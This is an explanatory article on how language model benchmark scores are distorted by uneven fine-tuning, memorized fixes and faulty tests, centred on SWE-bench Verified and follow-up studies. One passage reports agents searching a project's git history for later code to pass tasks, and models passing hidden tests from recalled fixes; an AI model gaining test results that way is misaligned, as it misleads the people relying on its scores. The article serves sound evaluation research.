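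The finding applies at equal compute. Models with more compute still scored higher after the fine-tuning, so the finding doesn't mean that models stopped improving in 2023. But it changes how much credit a developer's methods deserve. As released, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, while the Pythia models scored no better than chance. After the same fine-tuning, all three families had nearly the same relationship between compute and accuracy.

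Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

### Do rankings agree better after practice?

If differences in practice distort scores, they should distort them differently on each benchmark, since a model may have had plenty of practice for one and none for another. Rankings on different benchmarks should then agree better once every model has practiced for all of them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

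They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0.

The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after practice. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two math benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55 before practice, which rose to 0.84 after.

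Rankings might agree better after fine-tuning because the fine-tuning imposes an order of its own, not because they are more accurate. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have trained on. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that the order comes from the models themselves. For instruction-tuned models, which have been through post-training, the average τ was only 0.51.

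The rankings after practice also largely followed a single factor, which rose with pretraining compute. This makes the method well suited to choosing a base model for further training. It is less suited to judging a developer's post-training, because it removes any advantage that moderate fine-tuning can reproduce.

The researchers dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. This selection favors the method, because the averages describe benchmarks on which practice works.

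### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and a substitute can introduce bias. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel fine-tuned a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. A researcher who compares models after such practice is also measuring how well the chosen data suits each of them.

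Their alternative uses the benchmark's own questions, almost entirely without the answers. It has two stages, both based on the reinforcement learning method GRPO:

1. The model trains on one question with its correct answer. It makes 32 attempts at a time and is rewarded for those that get the answer right. One question can't teach it much mathematics, but it can teach the expected form of an answer.
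2. The model then trains on the benchmark's other questions without their answers. It again makes 32 attempts at each, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Attempts that match it earn a reward.

Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts at a problem end in 73, 10 end in 71 and the rest are scattered. Those 14 attempts are rewarded, and the model becomes more likely to answer 73. If the right answer is 71, the training reinforces a mistake. The method works only when a model's most common answer is usually right, or at least right more often than a single attempt.

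The first stage helps to ensure this. On a test of medical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel skipped this stage for one small model, which then learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases. Because its attempts agreed, it received the reward nearly every time, but only 25% of the diagnoses were correct. With both stages in place, the choice of the single example hardly mattered, as three different choices changed the MATH500 score by less than one point.

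Because the second stage trained models on test questions, the researchers checked whether the models were only memorizing answers. They split MATH500 at random into halves of 250 questions, ran the second stage on one half and tested 11 models on both. Every model scored almost the same on both halves, and only slightly lower on the unused one. The models had therefore learned something that applied to the whole benchmark, not just answers to particular questions.

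The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, these versions led their base model by an average of 27.07 points. After all the models had gone through the two stages, the lead nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. However, the versions that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its much stronger R1 model kept a consistent advantage.

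The two sets of scores are not quite comparable. The scores before practice came from earlier papers, while Wang and Heckel measured those after practice themselves, with answers limited to 3,072 tokens. This difference probably explains some odd results, such as a fine-tuned Llama model scoring 50.0% on MATH500 in its original paper but 46.3% after the extra practice. But its base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, far more than a change of settings is likely to explain. The base model had scored 0.6% mostly because it didn't answer in the expected way.

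### Ability or familiarity

These results raise the question of whether post-training gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it better at showing the ones it has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this without any extra training, by giving base models and their reinforcement-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. If reinforcement training had taught a model to solve new kinds of problems, the model should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts the base model gets.

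The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but usually fewer when given many. On a set of difficult math problems held out from training, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1%. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, its pass@1 rose to 28.3% and its pass@256 fell to 63.9%. Training made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it no longer solved a few others within 256 attempts.

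The pattern was similar for code. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained with reinforcement learning on 12,000 programming problems. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the model solved 23 at least once before that training and 20 after it. It had already solved all but one of those 20 before the training. A wrong program rarely passes every test by luck, so these successes are more trustworthy than correct final answers in mathematics, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning.

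Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. This fits Wang and Heckel's finding that DeepSeek's distilled models kept their lead after equal practice. These two results, reached by different testing methods, suggest that distillation can add ability, while many of the reinforcement learning gains of that period came from better use of existing ability.

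Better use of existing ability can still be valuable. A programmer who asks for a function gets one answer and can't easily pick the correct program out of 256. Raising the chance of success from one in ten to three in ten is a real improvement for that programmer, even if the base model would have found the solution with enough attempts. The finding matters more for claims that a training method teaches models to reason in new ways.

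The result may also depend on the training. Yue and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion parameters on tasks answered in one go, and they suggested that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps might produce new abilities. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that raised the small model Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 26.0% to 36.7% and its pass@16 from 34.4% to 46.3%. But 16 attempts are far fewer than 256, so the base model might still catch up with more.

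### Potential and performance as shipped

Zhang and colleagues call the performance a model can reach after practice its "potential", and they recommend measuring it alongside ordinary scores. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data should care about potential, since fine-tuning will remove many of the differences in how models were prepared. Most people use a model as its developer ships it, so the ordinary score is a better guide for them.

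Fine-tuning also requires either access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service. Many commercial developers make this difficult or impossible, so outsiders can't apply the method to some of the models they most want to compare. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. When Wang and Heckel ran a trial with a very small model on GSM8K, their method took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while supervised fine-tuning on the math data that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had used took 32 times as long as the ordinary test.

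### From mathematics to code

None of the studies that compared models after equal practice included a coding benchmark. They used tests of knowledge, language, mathematics and, in one case, medical diagnosis. The claim that the same distortion affects coding scores is therefore an inference, but it is plausible because repository tasks have more conventions to learn than multiple-choice questions do, such as how to use the scaffold's tools and format a patch.

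Some evidence suggests that preparation matters for code as well. *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) repeats the pretraining of several code models under one setup, which equalizes their preparation at an earlier stage. The model T5-learning then produced the exact reference fix 16.6% of the time on one bug-fixing test, compared with 10% in its original paper.

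Majority voting can't be applied to code directly in the way it is to math, as Wang and Heckel acknowledge. Correct solutions to a math problem end in the same number, but correct programs for the same task seldom have the same text. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) solved part of this problem by running many of a model's programs on the same inputs and treating the most common output for each input as correct. This method needs test inputs but no expected outputs.

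They trained Qwen3-4B this way on half of LiveCodeBench. Its average score rose from 30.8% to 36.6% on that half and from 31.6% to 34.5% on the other half. The smaller gain on unused problems suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the training problems, unlike in the MATH500 check. But each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for the difference.

Agreement between programs was a weak sign that they were right. Xu and colleagues had each model write its own test inputs, then checked its programs against the benchmark's hidden tests. Among programs that agreed with the majority on every input, 44% were wrong for Qwen3-4B and 52% for the larger Qwen3-8B. Many programs shared the same bug, or the inputs missed the case that mattered. Disagreement was much more informative, since programs that matched the majority on half the inputs or fewer were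 wrong more than 91% of the time.

Their method therefore only makes the outliers less likely and never rewards agreement. It produced the LiveCodeBench gains mentioned above, and the model's average score on three other sets of programming problems, which it had not trained on, also rose from 13.8% to 25.4%. So the model learned more than the quirks of one benchmark, though all four sets consist of contest-style problems.

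Neither team used its method to compare a base model with its fine-tuned versions, so there is still no coding counterpart to the 27-point result. Xu and colleagues' method would be a reasonable basis for such a comparison on short problems. Repository patches are harder because a patch changes part of a large system, and someone would first have to decide which behavior to compare and build an environment to run it in.

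### The same practice for four versions of a coding model

The closest thing to a direct test on repository tasks is an experiment with a different purpose. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix software issues through a fixed routine in which it finds the relevant file and then edits it, and separately writes tests for the bug. The team wanted to know whether this training would also help the model work as an agent, which chooses its own steps and tools.

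The researchers compared four versions of a model: the base model, the model after training on about 150 billion more tokens, drawn largely from GitHub issues and code changes, the model after further training on worked examples of reasoning, and the final model after reinforcement learning. They excluded every project in SWE-bench Verified from the GitHub data. They then fine-tuned each version on the same recordings of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent, and varied the number of recordings from zero to 5,016.

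Before this practice, the third version did better as an agent than the final one. The team suspects that reinforcement learning had tied the final version too closely to the fixed routine. After practice, the final version did better in nearly all settings. Comparing the two without practice would have made the reinforcement learning look harmful.

The final version, however, still outperformed the base model. After training on about 100 recordings, it matched the best score that the base model reached with all 5,016. After both had trained on the full set, they were tested on SWE-bench Verified in three runs each. The agent built on the base model succeeded in 578 of 1,500 attempts (39%), and the one built on the final version succeeded in 718 (48%).

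This does not necessarily contradict the results from mathematics, where equal practice closed most of the gap, because here the practice was equal only in the last step. The final version had already trained on an enormous amount of issue fixing, and a few thousand recordings could hardly make up for that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues require enough practice to make earlier differences unimportant, and this experiment may not have provided it. The remaining nine points could be skill, earlier practice at the same kind of task, or both.

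Results on two other benchmarks suggest that part of the lead was specific to SWE-bench Verified. One has more recent issues, and the other has issues in nine programming languages besides Python. On both, the final version was clearly ahead when the agents had little practice, but the base model came closer as the number of recordings grew. Both benchmarks still test only issue fixing, so they don't measure whether the training helps with other programming work. Shibaev and colleagues tested that separately, with public checkpoints trained on issue fixing.

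## SWE-bench Verified: remembered fixes and unfair tests

For about a year and a half, developers routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in the Kimi-Dev experiment, when they released models. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version, stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's reasons were that many of the tests reject correct solutions and that the leading models had seen some of the answers in training.

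### Two rounds of human review

The original SWE-bench contained tasks that no model could reasonably pass. Some tests required details that were not in the issue, some issues were too vague to determine the right behavior, and some tests failed for unrelated reasons, such as a different version of Python. In the Latent Space podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, the researcher Olivia Watkins recalls that OpenAI hired almost a hundred software engineers to remove these tasks. Three engineers independently judged each of the 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 OpenAI released the 500 it kept.

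By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. It took the 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. A further team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4%:

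| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for features the issue doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and one of its parts, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue asks pyreverse to read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. If a program marks a variable `a` as text, the diagram should show `a : String`. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. If a model's patch draws the right diagram but gives its function a different name, the test file crashes before checking anything.

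Correct repairs often differ from the developer's fix. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. Of these, 45 differed from the developer's code, and some changed a different part of the program.

The task sympy-18199 has a wide test. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by a given number. The issue reports that when the function is asked for numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17, it omits 0, even though 289 is 17 × 17 and both remainders are zero. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and it also made the function work when the divisor isn't prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description mentions only the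 missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two issues.

Both tasks had passed the 2024 screening. Watkins says faults are much easier to find when a reviewer can compare the tests with a strong model's best attempt, but in 2024 no model was strong enough to provide many such attempts.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, so it does not show that most of the benchmark is faulty. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. They probably have fewer tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 passed them reliably, but o3 may have passed some unfair tests because it had memorized what they required.

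### A ceiling near 84%

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved the other 418 and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so scores from honest problem-solving should level off near 84%.

By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9%, and Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, congratulated the company on the discussion site Hacker News. At that score, the model passed about 470 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks outside the faulty group, it must also have passed at least about 52 of the 82 faulty ones, or 63%.

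The arithmetic doesn't prove that models remembered the fixes, though memory is an obvious explanation. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a capable model might pass some of the difficult ones by guessing. The test file for pylint-4551 also imports a function called `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's style could well choose the name `get_annotation` on its own. The reviewers may also have been too strict. According to Latent Space, the original SWE-bench team put the ceiling between 87% and 95%, which would leave 25 to 65 tasks that can't fairly be passed.

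A model may also find the answer during the test, which inflates its score even if it has no memory of the fix. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users caught agents searching a project's git history, its record of past changes, for information about later versions of the code. When the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it deletes all history after the issue and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Anthropic has also argued that memorization does not explain its model's results. *Section 6*, a summary of part of the model's system card, reports that the model's SWE-bench results held up after tasks with signs of memorization were removed.

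Scores below the 84% ceiling can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks (80%), including 31 faulty ones that it passed from memory. It has solved 369 of the 418 fair tasks. A second model that remembers nothing and solves 390 fair tasks would score 78% and rank below the first, even though it is better at the work the benchmark is meant to test. Watkins said it was hard to say where the true ceiling lies, but that models without contamination might already have reached it.

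### Asking models what they remember

One of those 31 tasks, django-14725, helped set off OpenAI's investigation. Its hidden tests use a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions this parameter and dates it to Django versions "around 4.1 or 4.2". The reasoning then describes the code at hand as probably older, and includes a plan to add the parameter and a prediction that hidden tests will check the new behavior.

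OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version. A model can learn from these notes without seeing a benchmark task, and a programmer who knows Django well might remember the parameter too. But the task asks for a repair to the code as it stood before that version, and remembering a detail from the later version lets the model pass a test that would otherwise be unfair. This case shows that GPT-5.2 used what it remembered when attempting the task, not just that it had been exposed to the information. It is only one task, though, and OpenAI hasn't reported how many of the other 30 successes also relied on remembered details.

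To look for memorized tasks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out what the other model knew about the task and could change its approach after each answer. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply, such as "Let me be precise about the wording", which makes a direct answer more likely. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the reply contained, on a scale from no contamination to strong contamination. GPT-5 might have given the answer away in its questions, so a second judge checked the strong cases for this, and OpenAI staff read the published examples.

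All three models reproduced parts of a fix or an issue word for word on at least some tasks. OpenAI published one example for each model, and some of the examples are more convincing than others.

Gemini gave the clearest example of a remembered fix. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the task number for a problem about line breaks in Django usernames. Gemini named the right file, quoted both lines that the gold patch changes, with the right line numbers, and replaced the dollar sign with the correct symbol.

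GPT-5.2 received the number of another Django task, django-11451, and part of its issue title. The issue is that Django's login function queries the database even when it has no username. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two new lines of the gold patch exactly, which is strong evidence that it had seen the fix, but it put them in the wrong place. The gold patch adds them after a step that looks for the username under another label, such as "email". GPT-5.2 added them before that step, which would have introduced a new bug because the function would reject any request that supplies the username under another label.

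Claude's example comes from Astropy, an astronomy library. Claude quoted a two-line comment and the four lines of code beneath it word for word. But the gold patch deletes these lines, so any model can read them while working on the task. GPT-5 had also revealed in its question that the fix stops an automatic conversion, which those lines perform. The answer shows that Claude had memorized a piece of Astropy, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude knew the fix.

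The probe detected exposure, as intended, but it can't show how much exposure raised any model's score, partly because OpenAI didn't publish the share of the 500 tasks on which each model showed strong contamination. Also, a model that produces an answer after 15 turns of questioning may not recall it during an ordinary attempt.

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) examined that difference on a small scale. Song gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the issue text of nine tasks without any of the code, and had it write a patch for each task in five separate sessions. On each of the two Django tasks from OpenAI's probe, it wrote the same patch in all five sessions, without any analysis and in less than six seconds on average. All ten patches passed the tests. On the Astropy task, it began by analyzing the problem and wrote a different patch each time. Those patches also fitted the file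 that it hadn't been shown, so it had evidently memorized the old code but still had to work out the fix.

Nine tasks are too few to estimate how common such recall is. Identical patches are weak evidence on their own, because a two-line fix leaves little room for variety. Stronger evidence is that patches written without sight of the code passed every time. But memory raises a score only on tasks the model would otherwise fail, and a strong model would probably have solved both Django tasks anyway, since the fixes are short and simple.

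### Naming the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) had already found signs of exposure with a simpler test in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic an issue's text and the project's name, but no code or file list. Each model had to name a file that the fix would change, and its answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a path in the gold patch.

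A correct answer isn't suspicious in itself. Anyone who knows Django might guess that a problem with the username validator belongs in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. The researchers therefore compared several groups of tasks. These are the results for o3, the most accurate model on SWE-bench Verified, with a second column for issues that don't mention any file paths or import statements:

| Group of tasks | All issues | Issues without paths |
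|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

The best result on other projects was 53% according to the paper's abstract, slightly below the figure for o3 in its chart. All ten models did much better on SWE-bench Verified than on those projects, which include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. These are at least as well known as most projects in the benchmark, so familiarity with popular code doesn't easily explain the gap.

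The drop within the same projects is more informative, and it has two steps. The first, from 76% to 69%, may just reflect the 2024 screening, which favored clearly written issues. The screening is unlikely to explain the second, from 69% to 59%, because many tasks in the 69% group are ones that OpenAI's reviewers examined and left out, which should have lowered that group's score. Familiarity with the older issues and their fixes is a plausible cause. Newer issues might also be harder to locate in the code, for example because developers have moved files since the models were trained.

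In another experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also occurred in the human version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. In a third experiment, they gave models only the code just before a change and asked them to continue it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 12.1% of the tasks, and Claude 4 Opus in 31.6%. This test had no comparison group, and some passages may be short enough for a good model to predict without having seen them.

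These experiments are good evidence of exposure, and stronger than OpenAI's individual examples, because they cover hundreds of tasks and most include a comparison. But they don't measure how much exposure affects the benchmark score. During a normal run, the model can search the whole codebase, so knowing the right file in advance may save it only a few commands, and writing the repair is usually harder than finding the file.

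### Scores without the suspect tasks

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect on scores by removing the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen and recalculating its score. It counts a task as contaminated if the model trained on the project and the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Model developers usually train on recent copies of public code, so a fix that was still there at the cutoff is probably in the training data.

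The first condition is hard to check for commercial models, whose training data is secret. The researchers show the model a piece of code from the project that stops just before an unusual word, then check whether the model produces that word. They choose words that occur in few other projects and that the preceding code doesn't give away, in passages that the project repeats. If a model that never saw the project would guess such a word with probability P₀, the chance of at least k correct answers in n attempts is

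p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

A rate of about 8% worked best for Python. In 50 attempts, a model that had not seen the project would average four correct words and get ten or more only about 0.6% of the time. A model that gets ten right has therefore very likely seen the project. The actual method also gives more weight to rarer, harder-to-predict words.

To check the second condition, a program searches the project's code at the cutoff date for the lines of the fix. If the code has changed too much for a clear match, the program puts the later code into the old version and runs the task's tests. The researchers checked the whole procedure on open models with known training data. For one, StarCoder2, the procedure flagged 98% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that were in its training data and 9% of those that weren't.

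They then applied it to submissions on two public leaderboards. One was for SWE-bench Verified and the other for the Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several languages. The top ten entries on each include the following:

| Entry | All tasks | Remaining tasks | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: Doubao-Seed with TRAE | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 5.2% |
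| SWE-bench Verified: Claude 4 Sonnet with OpenHands | 70.4% | 62.1% | 8.3 | 11.8% |
| Multi-SWE-bench: Llama 4 with SWE-agent | 15.6% | 6.9% | 8.7 | 55.9% |

The second and third rows show the largest relative falls among the top ten on each leaderboard. The falls in percentage points are nearly the same, although the relative fall is almost five times as large on Multi-SWE-bench. The Llama 4 figure is based on very few successes, as the model solved 20 of the 128 tasks and 4 of the 58 that remained. If 6 of its 20 successes had been among those 58, instead of 4, the relative fall would have been 34%.

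On SWE-bench Verified, the procedure removed about two thirds of the tasks and left 174 for most of the top entries. The remaining tasks are harder on average. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 14.4% of them, compared with 8.4% of the full set, and the share of the easiest tasks is smaller. If the remaining tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, Claude 4 Sonnet would have scored about 65.1% on them, a fall of 5.3 points instead of 8.3. The same adjustment reduces Doubao-Seed's fall from 4.1 points to 1.2.

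Part of what remains could be due to chance, since a score of 62% on 174 tasks has a standard error of 3.7 points. All ten top entries did worse on the remaining tasks, but this is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because the entries were tested on largely the same tasks and seven of them used Claude 4 models.

Wu and colleagues report that memory matters most on difficult tasks, because every top-ten score on the one-to-four-hour tasks fell by at least 20% in relative terms. But these scores are based on few tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet with OpenHands solved 14 of the 42 tasks and 6 of the 25 that remained. If it had solved two more of the 25, its score would have fallen by only 4%.

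They also found that the gap has narrowed with newer models. The best GPT-4 entry's score fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative drop of 42.5%, while the best GPT-5 entry's score fell from 71.8% to 64.4%, a relative drop of 10.3%. They conclude that newer models generalize better, which may be true, but the gap shrank only from 9.5 to 7.4 percentage points. Much of the improvement in the relative figure comes from dividing by a higher score.

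BenchChecker measures a difference in scores, which the probes and the file test could not, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. For commercial models, every project met the first condition, so the second alone decided which tasks stayed. The tasks that stayed are mostly ones whose fix developers had since removed or rewritten. Such fixes may come from parts of a program that are harder to work on, and models would then do worse on them even without contamination. The measured difference could also understate the effect of memory, because a model could have seen these fixes in an older copy of the code or in an online discussion.

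### The co-creator's reply

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive in the withdrawal, since a contaminated benchmark can make competitors, especially open models, look better than they are. But Latent Space pointed out that OpenAI's models weren't leading on the replacement.

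Press agrees that SWE-bench Verified is saturated but explains this differently. In the April comment on Hacker News, Press put saturation at 93.9%, said that any model below that figure still had room for growth, and added that all benchmarks become saturated eventually. In June, Press (2026) disputed the claim that benchmarks built from public code are invalid because models have trained on the answers. Press wrote on X that scores on such benchmarks start near zero, "showing models don't memorize answers."

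The early results support part of this argument. Claude 2 solved only about 2% of the original SWE-bench even though the fixes had been public for some time, so training on public code clearly didn't give that model the answers. Press also refers to ProgramBench, a newer benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an existing program, such as the database SQLite. According to its abstract, quoted on Hacker News, none of nine models fully solved any of the 200 tasks. The best systems in the BenchChecker study still solved 62% to 75% of the tasks that remained after filtering, so memory seems unlikely to explain most of the rise from 2%.

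But a score near zero doesn't show that a model remembers nothing. CodeLlama, an early model, often returned placeholders instead of a patch, and a model that can't write a valid patch can't use a fix it remembers. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, the planted leaks likewise gave no visible advantage at the end of pretraining, but post-training brought the advantage back.

The tasks have also become far better known since 2023, and people have published their fixes in more places. Newer models may remember more of these fixes, as the rise from 12.1% to 31.6% between two Claude models suggests. ProgramBench doesn't settle whether they do, because a program like SQLite is far too long to reproduce from memory, while many fixes in SWE-bench Verified are only a few lines.

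The claim about saturation has a different weakness. A model at 84% can still improve in Press's sense, since others have scored higher. But if OpenAI's audit is right, a model that has solved all the fair tasks can gain points only by meeting requirements missing from the issue descriptions. Mia Glaese, who leads the OpenAI teams responsible for this work, told Latent Space that the benchmark had begun to measure how well an agent guesses function names.

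These problems cast little doubt on large differences in score. A model that scores 80% is almost certainly better at fixing issues than one that scores 40%, because the 82 faulty tasks could account for at most 16 points of the 40-point difference. But a three-point lead near the top of the leaderboard is only 15 tasks, all of which could be faulty.

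## Models trained to fix issues, tested on other Django tasks

A higher score on SWE-bench Verified shows only that a model has become better at fixing issues, even if remembered fixes and unfair tests played no part in the gain. Programmers also write new functions, finish half-written ones and repair code they have just broken. In August 2026, Shibaev and colleagues at JetBrains Research published the most direct test so far of whether training aimed at SWE-bench improves that other work too. They found that it mostly does not, but part of the result is due to testing the models without a scaffold after they had learned to work in one.

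### Three tasks from one codebase

The team chose Django because it supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. If practice at fixing issues makes a model a better programmer, the improvement should be easiest to find in the codebase that dominates the benchmark. The researchers took version 4.0.4, from April 2022, and built three tasks around its methods, which are functions that belong to a class:

- Writing a method: the model sees a file with the body of one method removed, along with the method's opening line and a description of what it should do.
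- Completing a method: the model sees a file up to about the middle of a method and must supply the rest, without a description.
- Repairing a method: the model sees a whole file in which one method is faulty, plus the error output from Django's tests. It must work out which method is at fault and return a correct version.

The methods have a median length of four lines. One example sets an article's creation date if the article is new and then saves the article. Django's programmers had left 78% of the test methods without a description, so another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote descriptions in a standard form. Most of the faulty methods for the repair task are failed attempts by three Qwen3 models of different sizes. The largest, Qwen3-32B, is also one of the models tested.

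To find out which of Django's tests check a given method, the team replaced the method's body with a line that returns nothing and recorded which tests then failed. They used those tests to grade the model's answer, and dropped the method if no test failed.

The researchers also trained models on these tasks. Splitting the methods randomly into training and test sets would have leaked answers, because Django classes inherit from one another and a child class often contains a near copy of its parent's method. The researchers therefore put each class in the same set as all its ancestors and descendants, which left 3,180 methods for training and 359 for testing.

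The evaluation also included 341 LiveCodeBench problems published after October 1, 2024, as a more distant comparison. Each model had one attempt per item at temperature 0. Django's code has been public for years, so the models may well have memorized some of the methods in the Django tasks, but a checkpoint and its base model share most of that advantage.

### What seven checkpoints gained and lost

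The team tested seven public checkpoints that other groups had trained to fix issues. Six of them had learned from recorded trajectories, while DeepSWE-Preview had learned by reinforcement learning. The table gives the base models' scores in per cent and each checkpoint's change in points:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
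| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 1.8 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
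| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 23.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 61.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven checkpoints gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, according to their developers' reports. The 28 other comparisons showed 10 improvements and 18 declines. The paper's text says that five of the seven checkpoints declined on most of the benchmarks, but its table shows that only OpenHands LM, Skywork-SWE and the two SWE-agent models did. The two R2EGym models each improved on two benchmarks and declined on two.

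Six of the seven checkpoints improved slightly at writing methods, but six declined at completing them and six at repairing them. The decline at repair is surprising, since repair is the Django task that most resembles fixing an issue.

Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. A score of 60% on 359 items has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 359), or about 2.6 points. If the paired standard error of a difference is about the same, as it is on many benchmarks, a change has to exceed roughly 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Ten of the 28 changes do, and all ten are declines. SWE-agent-LM-7B accounts for four and OpenHands LM for two. The other four are those of R2EGym-7B-Agent at completion and the other three Qwen2.5-Coder-32B checkpoints at repair.

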